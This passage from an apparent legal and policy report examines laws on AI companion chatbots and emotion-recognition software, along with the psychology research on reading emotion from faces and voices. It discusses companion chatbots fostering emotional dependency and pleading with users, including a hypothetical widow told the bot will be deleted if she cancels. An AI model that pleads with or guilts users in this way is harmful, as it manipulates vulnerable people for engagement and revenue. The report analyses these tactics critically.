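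*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California. In 辛's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what form the relationship takes, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft rules treat users as vulnerable and write social values into the design. Washington and Oregon have moved partway towards the Chinese approach, but only for minors.

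### A voluntary standard

IEEE 7014.1-2026, the engineering standard whose working group McStay chaired, is a voluntary counterpart to these laws. It covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that people use as a partner or companion. Companies anywhere can adopt it without waiting for a legislature to define a companion chatbot, and engineers can use it to decide how a product should talk about feelings.

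McStay recommends explaining weak empathy to users and steering distressed people towards human help. These recommendations go further than many disclosure laws, and they would benefit adults too. But IEEE cannot fine a company that ignores its standard, and a company whose revenue depends on users' attachment has the least reason to adopt it. The standard could still gain legal force indirectly if a public hospital required it in a contract for a companion robot, or if a court consulted it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

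### Vague terms and lonely users

The terms "emotional dependency", "excessive" and "continuing emotional interaction" have no settled limits. Companies that cannot tell what is legal may remove harmless products, and officials have wide discretion over which companies to pursue. The July closures in China give this objection some weight, because the Measures prohibit virtual partners only for minors, but the three companies also withdrew personas from adults.

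Consumer law also relies on vague terms, and legislators can reduce the time companies wait for case law to clarify them by combining a general duty with a list of examples. They might presume, for instance, that a chatbot violates the duty if it discourages a child from seeing friends. The list would clarify how the duty applies to the most common tactics, and the general duty would cover new ones.

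Another objection is that these laws could take comfort away from people who have little of it. A third of Americans aged 50 to 80 said they had felt lonely in the past year. Just Security cites research in which even brief chatbot conversations eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. More than half of China's 323 million people aged 60 and over have no children living at home, and some of them may have no one to talk to except a chatbot.

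The laws still allow chatbots to comfort people. Article 6 of China's Measures encourages companionship for the elderly, and Roeingh reads the KIDS Act as targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependence. A chatbot can be kind to a lonely man without making him feel guilty for going out. But a memory limit or a ban on virtual partners removes a feature from everyone the law covers, including people the feature has helped. That loss is easier to justify for children, who have less experience of relationships and do not usually pay for the product themselves, than for adults who knowingly chose a companion.

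The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, D.C., prefers to leave the choice to families. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parental controls account for differences between children better than bans or sweeping restrictions. But parental controls don't protect adults, and they work for children only if parents know what their children are doing. In the French survey, only 26% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds thought their children used general-purpose AI weekly, while 40% of the children said they did.

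### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict or compel speech, so companies can challenge both required notices and limits on what a chatbot says. The main test for required notices comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. A state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" fits that description, but "This chatbot cannot feel love" is more open to challenge because a company could call it a disputed philosophical claim.

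Courts can also reject a required factual notice if it is too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against California's requirement that unlicensed pregnancy centres state prominently that they had no licence, partly because the notice could drown out the centres' own message. An AI companion company might make the same argument about hourly reminders, though one line of text an hour is a much lighter burden.

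Courts may also block laws that require risk assessments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California rule that required online companies to assess and report whether their services could expose children to harmful content. In the court's view, the rule forced companies to give opinions on controversial matters. A law on emotional dependence would be more likely to survive a challenge if it required companies to report on their products' memory and notifications rather than on which messages might harm a child.

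Before a court can apply the First Amendment to limits on affectionate messages, it has to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. This question arose in a federal lawsuit in Florida against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

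If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, a ban on telling a child "I'll be lonely without you" restricts speech based on its content, and a state would normally have to show that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California failed to show this in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it defended its ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court found that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. A state defending a limit on simulated affection would likewise need evidence that the affection causes harm and an explanation of why parental controls or a notice would not be enough.

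States will probably reply that they are regulating a product's design, not its message. The Ninth Circuit gave that argument some support in September 2025, when it let most of California's law on addictive feeds for minors stand but blocked a rule on displaying the number of "likes". By that logic, limits on memory, push notifications and obstacles to leaving would be easier to defend than a list of things a chatbot may not say. Bans on simulated abandonment fall in between, because the tactic uses only words but is meant to keep a child from closing the app.

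## Consumer-protection law and enforcement cases

The Washington and Oregon companion chatbot laws allow a chatbot's pleas to adults, but general consumer law may forbid them because it protects adults as well as minors. In the EU and the United States, an authority would ask whether a business misled people or put unfair pressure on them, and whether this was likely to affect their decisions.

### Misleading and aggressive practices in the EU

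The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every statement is true. The deception must concern something relevant, such as the results a buyer can expect from the product, and must be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Article 7 applies a similar test to businesses that leave out important information.

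Article 8 covers aggressive practices. An authority must show that a business used harassment, coercion or undue influence, and that this was likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and so change her decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without threatening force. Article 9 lists factors to consider, including persistence, obstacles to cancelling a contract, and exploiting a misfortune that the business knows about and that is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

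A transactional decision does not have to involve a payment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed successor to the Directive would expressly include the decision to continue using a service. They describe this as clarifying how authorities already interpret the current law. A message that keeps a user in a free conversation for another hour may therefore be enough to influence a transactional decision.

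The Directive's annex lists practices that are unfair whatever their effect. One is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. A companion chatbot makes much the same appeal when it tells users that the company will switch it off unless they renew their subscriptions. But a chatbot has no job or livelihood, so an authority would probably have to rely on the general tests.

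### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. Similar conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm apply. The maximum fines for breaching either ban are the same as for inferring workers' emotions.

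Recital 29 includes psychological and financial harm, as well as harm that accumulates over time. This is relevant to companion chatbots, whose effects may build up over months of harmless-looking messages. However, the Act's threshold of significant harm is much higher than the one in consumer law, which requires only that the practice is likely to change a decision. A user who pays €15 for another month after a tearful message from a chatbot has made a transactional decision but has hardly suffered significant harm. Loneliness is also hard to fit into Article 5(1)(b), since people of any age and income can be lonely. Roeingh observes that lawmakers did not design these bans with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

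### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It would keep the substance of the Directive and add nearly twenty specific obligations for online business. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main reason for the change is that the Commission wants to pursue some widespread infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly in all member states.

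Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms, which may not include an app in which each user talks privately to a chatbot. The current Directive's definition of a vulnerable consumer mentions infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, which might cover a recent bereavement but not ordinary loneliness.

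Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that adults would be able to switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or that it could reasonably have foreseen would do so. Emotional display could be one of these features. The Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (2026), summarising press accounts of a leaked draft, reports that users could disable functions through which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to prolong their use. The most attached users are probably the least likely to use these controls, as with the off switch China plans for humanoid robots.

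The leaked draft also blacklisted ten designs, reproduced in Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*. Companies that offer AI companions might use at least three of them: presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, constantly pressing consumers to change a decision, and sending notifications that misleadingly imply that someone has contacted them. A notification reading "Mia misses you" could violate the last of these. But if the user knows that Mia is a chatbot, and Mia did generate a message, the company could argue that the notification was accurate. The Commission could later add designs to the blacklist without new legislation.

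The proposal would give less protection to people whose emotions a company infers in order to advertise to them. It would ban advertising based on profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses specially protected data, such as health data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising does not include it. A company might therefore be able to show an adult an advertisement because she sounded sad, unless her mood counted as health data or the advertisement broke one of the general rules.

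Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026) calls the category made up. It argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that such features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. This is a reasonable objection to the word "addictive", but it is less persuasive against giving users an off switch, because people who enjoy a feature can leave it on.

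The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to adopt positions on it. Germany objected in October, saying the EU should amend its existing directives instead, according to Cailian Press. The new rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, so they are unlikely to affect companies before 2028.

### The FTC's two tests

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When a business targets a particular group, such as children or older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It does not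 have to prove intent to deceive. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them.

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC set out this test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote it into the Act. Under the statement, financial losses and risks to health or safety count as injury, but emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This is a serious obstacle to any case about simulated affection in which the user lost no money and suffered no harm to their health.

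Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC need not act on their complaints. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and many of these laws let consumers sue.

The FTC may also use the deception test against state AI laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed policy statement in which the FTC warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. A company could try to use this warning against a limit on what its chatbot may say, though a chatbot that stops telling users it loves them seems unlikely to mislead anyone.

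### A vendor that claims to measure emotion

Suppose a vendor tells the bank that its software "detects callers' emotions with 95% accuracy", based on a comparison with annotators' labels. The FTC's test is how a reasonable buyer would understand the claim. A call-centre manager would probably take it to mean that the software can tell which callers are angry, so the vendor would need evidence that it can do this, not only that its output agrees with the labels.

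The FTC has acted on similar claims. In 2025 it alleged that Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Workado agreed to an order that forbids such claims without evidence. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The agency had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they described as AI-powered.

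Active Listening was sold to businesses, like most emotion-scoring software. The EU's Directive protects only consumers, so it would cover exaggerated claims about a mood-sensing watch but not about a call-centre tool. A European bank that bought such a tool would have to rely on its contract or on national rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

The FTC might be able to use the unfairness test against the bank to help a caller whom the software wrongly labels as aggressive, even though she did not buy anything because of the vendor's claim. It brought a similar case in 2023, accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The system had wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and employees had followed or confronted some of them. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The caller's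 injury would need to be comparably serious, and a longer wait for a senior employee would not be enough.

A vendor can reduce its legal risk by making narrower claims. It might truthfully say that its stress scores agree with trained raters, but a bank using the scores could still treat them as a record of what its callers felt. How often such systems capture what people feel is a scientific question, which deception law addresses only if someone makes a claim about it.

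### A companion that pleads

Suppose a widow tries to cancel her subscription to a companion app. The chatbot has a record that her husband died in the spring. It tells her that it can't bear to lose her and that the company will delete it if she leaves.

An authority can check the statement about deletion. If the company keeps the character for a year in case she returns, the message is false and likely to affect her choice, so it probably meets both the American and European tests for deception. "I can't bear to lose you" is harder to challenge, because she knows she is talking to software. The company would argue that no reasonable customer takes such a line literally. An authority could respond that the line may influence her even if she does not believe it, but that is an argument about pressure rather than deception.

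European law on aggressive practices is better suited to that argument. The company controls a relationship that matters to the widow, and its chatbot makes the plea just as she tries to end her contract. The plea also exploits her bereavement, but the Directive requires that the business be aware of the misfortune. It is unclear whether a company "knows" something that its software has stored but no employee has read. The authority would also have to show that the plea was likely to significantly impair her freedom of choice, judged by how an average consumer, or an average member of a vulnerable group, would react.

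Under the American unfairness test, the company would argue that the customer could easily have avoided the injury by ignoring the plea and pressing "cancel". The FTC would need evidence that such messages change people's behavior, which controlled studies of manipulative farewells can provide. Paying for unwanted months would count as injury, but feeling guilty ordinarily would not.

If the chatbot pleads with her only to stay longer in a free conversation, the American case is even weaker, because she has lost no money. The company could also raise a stronger free-speech defence. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but "Don't go yet" is less clearly commercial than a request to renew a subscription.

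### HireVue's facial analysis

In November 2019, the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, whose software scored recorded job interviews. EPIC alleged that HireVue had deceptively denied using facial recognition and had unfairly used secret, unproven algorithms to assess applicants' cognitive ability, psychological traits and emotional intelligence. The FTC announced no action or finding on either allegation.

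HireVue said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because its language analysis had improved and facial analysis added little to its predictions for most jobs. It continued to score what applicants said.

The complaint and the bad publicity may have influenced this decision, but HireVue's explanation is also plausible, and the timing does not show which mattered more. HireVue had tested whether facial data helped to predict job performance, whereas critics of emotion inference ask whether software can recognise emotions correctly. Software could do so and still fail to predict performance.

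### The complaint and the fine against Replika

Three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC in January 2025 to investigate Replika's developer, Luka. Their complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). The groups alleged that Luka's marketing misrepresented scientific research, made unsupported claims about health benefits and used fake testimonials. They also alleged that Replika itself encouraged users to become emotionally dependent and urged them to pay for upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

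The FTC appears to have announced no action against Luka by early December 2026. The marketing allegations would be easier to prove, because the agency could compare the advertisements with the research they cited. The allegations about dependence would be harder to pursue, because the unfairness test does not usually count emotional harm.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million after finding that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately informed them about that use, and had no way to verify users' ages even though it claimed to exclude minors.

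These are findings under the GDPR. Concern about emotional harm prompted the Garante's first order, but the fine does not establish that Replika's affection made anyone dependent. A company could fix all three problems without changing the chatbot's personality.

### Character.AI

In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI in Florida. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In May 2025, Judge Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims of defective design and of deceptive and unfair trade practices under Florida law. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether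 they could support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence.

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled several other families' suits at the same time. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, but in at least one of these suits, the Texas case, the children had survived.

Several states began investigating Character.AI after the Florida lawsuit. The Illinois Attorney General reports that the states identified "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, which is weaker than a finding that the company broke the law.

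Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and two days later 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. The attorneys general feared that a buyer could lift the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access to some features. They were also concerned about private conversations in which users had discussed their mental health and relationships. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would pass to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

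Character.AI's bankruptcy makes enforcement harder, since people with claims against a bankrupt company usually share its remaining assets with other creditors. It also shows that another company may later hold what a user confided to a chatbot. The bankruptcy does not prove that Character.AI broke the law or that lawsuits caused its failure.

### The FTC's inquiry into companions

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC said that chatbots can effectively mimic emotions and intentions, which may lead some users, especially children and teenagers, to trust them and form relationships with them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, approve characters, and test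 for negative effects before and after release.

The inquiry is a fact-finding study rather than an enforcement action, although it could lead to a public report or stricter measures (Ticong, *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*). More than a year later, the FTC appears to have published no results. In February 2026, Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the agency about the risks to older users, citing the effects of ageing on memory, learning and emotional control (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026).

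### What cases can show about causes and frequency

A chat log can show what a chatbot said to a distressed user, whether it referred them to a crisis service and how it reacted when they tried to leave. If a lawsuit gets far enough, the company may also have to hand over internal documents that show what it knew about the risks. This evidence makes cases useful for learning how a product might harm someone. Some newer laws target tactics like those Replika and Character.AI have been accused of using.

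Cause is harder to establish, because the log cannot show what would have happened if the user had never opened the app. A court can examine his medical history, family life and expert testimony, but the settled cases ended before trial. Even a verdict would decide only whether the chatbot contributed to one person's death.

Court cases are even weaker evidence of how often chatbots harm users. Lawyers tend to choose serious and well-documented cases, and most people who have a bad experience never sue. People whom a chatbot helped do not appear in court records. Even a complete count of suicides among users would not show how many the chatbot caused. Roughly 10 in 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so one would expect about 100 suicides a year among a million users of that age even if the chatbot had no effect. Chance alone can easily move that number up or down by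 ten, so a product could cause ten deaths a year without a noticeable change in the total.

Companies can better measure how common these problems are, because they can count how often their chatbots plead with users and see what those users do next. The FTC asked seven of them how they monitor negative effects, and their unpublished answers may provide more evidence of frequency than the lawsuits have.

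## What studies of people show about inferring emotion

Recital 44 of the AI Act lists three scientific doubts that match, almost word for word, the shortcomings that *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found in research on faces. The paper reviewed studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Other psychologists interpret much of the same evidence more favourably.

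Some of the disagreement comes from confusing felt emotion, which is what a person experiences, with perceived emotion, which is what observers judge that person to be expressing. People around the world might all agree on what an angry face looks like even if angry people seldom make that face.

### Two theories of the face

The basic-emotion view, whose best-known proponent is the American psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few emotions are part of human biology and that each has a typical facial expression. In anger, for example, the brows draw together, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Supporters don't expect to see the whole pattern every time. They attribute the exceptions to influences separate from the emotion itself, such as deliberate suppression, cultural "dialects" and display rules, which are norms about what to show and to whom. On this view, a waiter who smiles at a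 rude customer is covering up an expression of anger.

Constructionists think that a word like "anger" names varied experiences that people learn to group together. An angry person may scowl, laugh or keep a blank face, depending on what is useful in the situation. On this view, the waiter's smile may be part of how he is angry at work rather than a cover for a suppressed scowl.

The choice of theory matters for software. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) point out in *The emotion–facial expression link* that if emotions are hardwired and show on the face, recognising them does not depend on who is looking. An engineer could then hope to correct for display rules and recover the emotion. If the constructionists are right, a better camera will not help much unless the software also has information about the person and the situation.

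### Matching faces to words

Ekman's most famous evidence comes from the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea who had little exposure to Western culture in the 1960s. In a 1971 study with Wallace Friesen, 189 adults and 130 children listened to short stories about emotional events and picked the photograph of a face that fitted each story. Their choices strongly supported the theory. Ekman also asked Fore people to show how their faces would look if they were in such stories. He played videos of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words and so would have been right about 17% of the time by guessing. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

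Many similar studies followed. In 2002, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 87 experiments on more than 22,000 people. When participants looked at faces posed by people from their own culture, the share who chose the predicted emotion ranged from 72% for fear to 93% for happiness. For faces from other cultures, the range was 58% to 88%.

The method inflates these figures. In about 95% of the studies, participants had to choose an emotion from a short list. Someone choosing among six emotions for a scowl cannot answer "confused" or "concentrating", and can often find the expected answer by ruling out the others. Happiness was usually the only pleasant emotion on the list, so participants could match it to a smile by telling pleasant from unpleasant. In one experiment that paired the same faces with other stories, people called scowling faces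 "determined" or "puzzled".

Agreement drops when people use their own words. In a 2018 study by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, participants from several countries labelled faces in their native languages. The expected emotion made up 25% to 49% of the answers, depending on the face.

Newer studies in remote communities also give weaker support than Ekman's. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment with 54 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza chose the predicted face more often than chance only when they could tell it from the alternative by how pleasant it looked. Of the 27 who had the least contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched a wide-eyed, gasping face to a story about fear. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently take that face as a threat to attack.

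Some participants don't read faces as signs of inner states. They describe the person with the gasping face as "looking". According to Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman in the 1960s, the researchers sometimes got such answers too and asked participants for an emotion word instead.

Almost all of these experiments used posed photographs. The person in the picture was probably not feeling the emotion, so the percentages measure how often observers agree with the researchers' expectations, not how well they detect feelings. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have mixed up three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read what someone feels, and how observers respond to an expression regardless of what the person feels. Posed faces are suited only to studying the third question.

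### What faces do during an emotion

Researchers have to record both people who are angry and people who are not to find out whether a scowl reveals anger. Barrett and colleagues judge such evidence by its reliability, specificity and generalisability, the three criteria behind the doubts in recital 44. A scowl is specific to anger only if it is rare in other emotions and in states such as confusion or indigestion. The results must also hold in small, remote societies to generalise. A fourth criterion, validity, requires independent evidence that the person is angry.

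They count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for reliability or specificity, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They found that studies almost never address validity, so their review focuses on the other three criteria.

In a typical experiment, participants watch a film clip or experience an event meant to cause an emotion, then report how they feel. Trained coders describe their facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of visible muscle actions. The review cites a pooled analysis of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. By the review's standards, this is weak evidence of reliability at best.

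*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later analysis by the same researchers, found that people feeling an emotion showed the full predicted expression only 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The average correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its predicted expression was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overall, the link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

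People make these faces far more reliably when posing than spontaneously, but even posed expressions aren't always clear. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants showed all the target emotions clearly when they worked from photographs, but only happiness and surprise when they worked from descriptions of situations.

Less is known about specificity, because most studies do not report how often people make the "angry" face without being angry. The available examples suggest that specificity is low. In one experiment, researchers gently held down the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. The predicted angry face appeared in 24% of the infants, while 54% made the supposed surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, more infants made the supposed joy face (37%) than the supposed fear face (13%). Infants may differ from adults, and the researchers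 could only assume what the babies felt.

Smiles are not specific to happiness in adults either. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is reputed to be genuine. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than his reported happiness did.

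On generalisability, the reviewers found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a small, remote society. Such a study would be the most demanding test of the claim that people everywhere make the same faces when they feel the same emotions. Ekman's work with the Fore instead tested how people matched and posed expressions.

### The basic-emotion reply

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from Durán and Fernández-Dols's figures. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in that field and in personality research. They also criticize the analysis for leaving out studies that compared the same person at different moments, and for excluding studies of amusement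 from its main estimate for happiness. They think a more complete set of studies would have shown an even stronger association.

Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. To support a theory of emotion, researchers need to show that emotions affect faces, and a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that they do. But squaring 0.30 gives 0.09, so differences in the intensity of feeling account for only about 9% of the differences in expression, which is too little for judging an individual.

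The objection about comparing people with themselves matters more in practice. Some people frown a lot and others hardly move their faces, so a change from someone's usual expression may be more informative than a single look at a stranger. An employer who records the same worker every day could build a baseline for that worker, but the bank usually has none for someone who phones twice a year.

The review by Barrett and colleagues is also more moderate than some summaries of it. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They present the review as a test of the popular belief that faces readily show emotions, rather than a verdict on Ekman's theory. They also criticise some of their own earlier papers for relying on posed faces.

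### Millions of videos

The best evidence for similarity across cultures comes from a much larger study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), which used neural networks to analyse 6 million online videos from 144 countries. One network labelled the facial expressions and another identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Expressions that people associate with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph were more common at sporting events. About 70% of these associations between expression and context held across 12 regions of the world.

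A network that processes the whole video might infer the context from the faces, which would make the result circular. Cowen and Prasad (2021) report in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the team addressed this problem by identifying the context of half of the videos from only their titles and descriptions. The results were much the same.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that facial expressions are arbitrary local customs. However, it did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. The expression labels came from a network trained on the judgements of annotators, whom the researchers did not coach because they wanted to learn how an average person would perceive each face. Someone who looks awed at a fireworks display may feel awe or may be performing for the camera. The study also compared how often expressions appear in different contexts,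 and a "triumphant" face could be five times as common at football matches as elsewhere even if most winners do not make it.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) also measured perceived emotion in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate facial expressions from photographs and rate what each expression conveyed. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning in the answers. People apparently see much more in faces than six basic emotions, which is evidence against both the simplest version of Ekman's theory and the view that faces convey little.

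### One face or a thousand

Another study did ask people what they felt. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watching short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes and other scenes. After each video, participants chose from 34 emotions and rated their intensity. The researchers then tested how well facial expressions predicted the average feeling each video caused.

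Predictions from a single recording of one person's face correlated only weakly with the average reported feeling (0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan). When the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers, the correlation rose to an estimated 0.70 and 0.80, respectively, because differences between individuals cancel out. A film studio might therefore learn a good deal from the faces of a test audience, but a recruiter who scores one applicant has only that person's expressions to use.

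The two countries differed mainly in how strongly people moved their faces. Expressions of joy, amusement and disgust were over 60% more pronounced in the North American and European sample than in Japan. A model built on American faces failed to predict what Japanese people felt, with a correlation of 0.01. After the researchers adjusted for the typical intensity in each country, the correlation rose to 0.67. This supports the basic-emotion idea that culture strengthens or weakens the same expressions. It also means software can fail completely in a new population even if the underlying expressions are similar.

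The study's conditions favoured facial expression, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively after some people in a pilot said they had held back. Only 61 people took part in Japan, although each watched hundreds of videos. Several of the researchers worked for Google or for Hume AI, which develops emotion-measuring software.

Even so, Cowen and colleagues reject the idea that a facial movement is diagnostic of a particular emotion. Their analysis found 12 kinds of feeling that average faces could distinguish, but it could not separate sadness from anger, which is a concern for a company that wants to tell angry customers from sad ones.

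### What the voice adds

The distinction between felt and perceived emotion also applies to the voice. In experiments, listeners can tell many emotions apart in recordings, which shows that voices convey shared meanings but not that the speakers felt those emotions. Evidence from remote societies is also thin. When 23 Shuar people in Ecuador matched emotional vocalisations to posed faces, their answers gave only weak support for universal meanings, and they took the test in Spanish, their second language.

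The voice may be a better clue to anger than the face, at least in families. Researchers filmed children at home for four days and picked out situations likely to cause anger, such as quarrels with siblings or a parent's refusal. The children raised their voices 42% of the time and whined about 21% of the time, but scowled only 16.2% of the time.

People often speak louder when they are angry, so a raised voice is a fairly reliable sign of anger, but it is not specific to anger. Children also shout during games, and the bank's caller may speak loudly because the line is bad. Even Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in the basic-emotion tradition, wrote in 2017 that no set of facial or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with an emotion.

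### Why the measures disagree

To check whether an expression reveals a feeling, researchers need another way to know what the person feels. They have three main options, which can produce different results for the same moment.

The first method is to ask people what they feel. Self-report comes closest to felt emotion, but people may not notice that they are angry, may not want to admit it, or may struggle to put feelings into words. Two people may also use "anxious" for different experiences. Cowen and colleagues offered people 34 emotions, each with a scale from 1 to 100, but could not tell how consistently the same person would answer if asked again.

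Observers avoid these problems, but they see only outward behavior and infer the rest from their own beliefs. If they have all learned that a scowl means anger, they will agree that a scowling chess player is angry, even if the player is enjoying the game. Others may mistake their agreement for accuracy.

People still have to interpret physiological measurements, even though these seem more objective because a sensor has no beliefs about emotion. Pooled results from hundreds of experiments show no dependable bodily pattern for any emotion. In anger, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other states. Studies of brain activity have reported patterns for particular emotions, but later studies have not reproduced them. To look for a pattern for anger, researchers must first decide when someone is angry, usually by asking the person or by assuming that an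 event caused anger.

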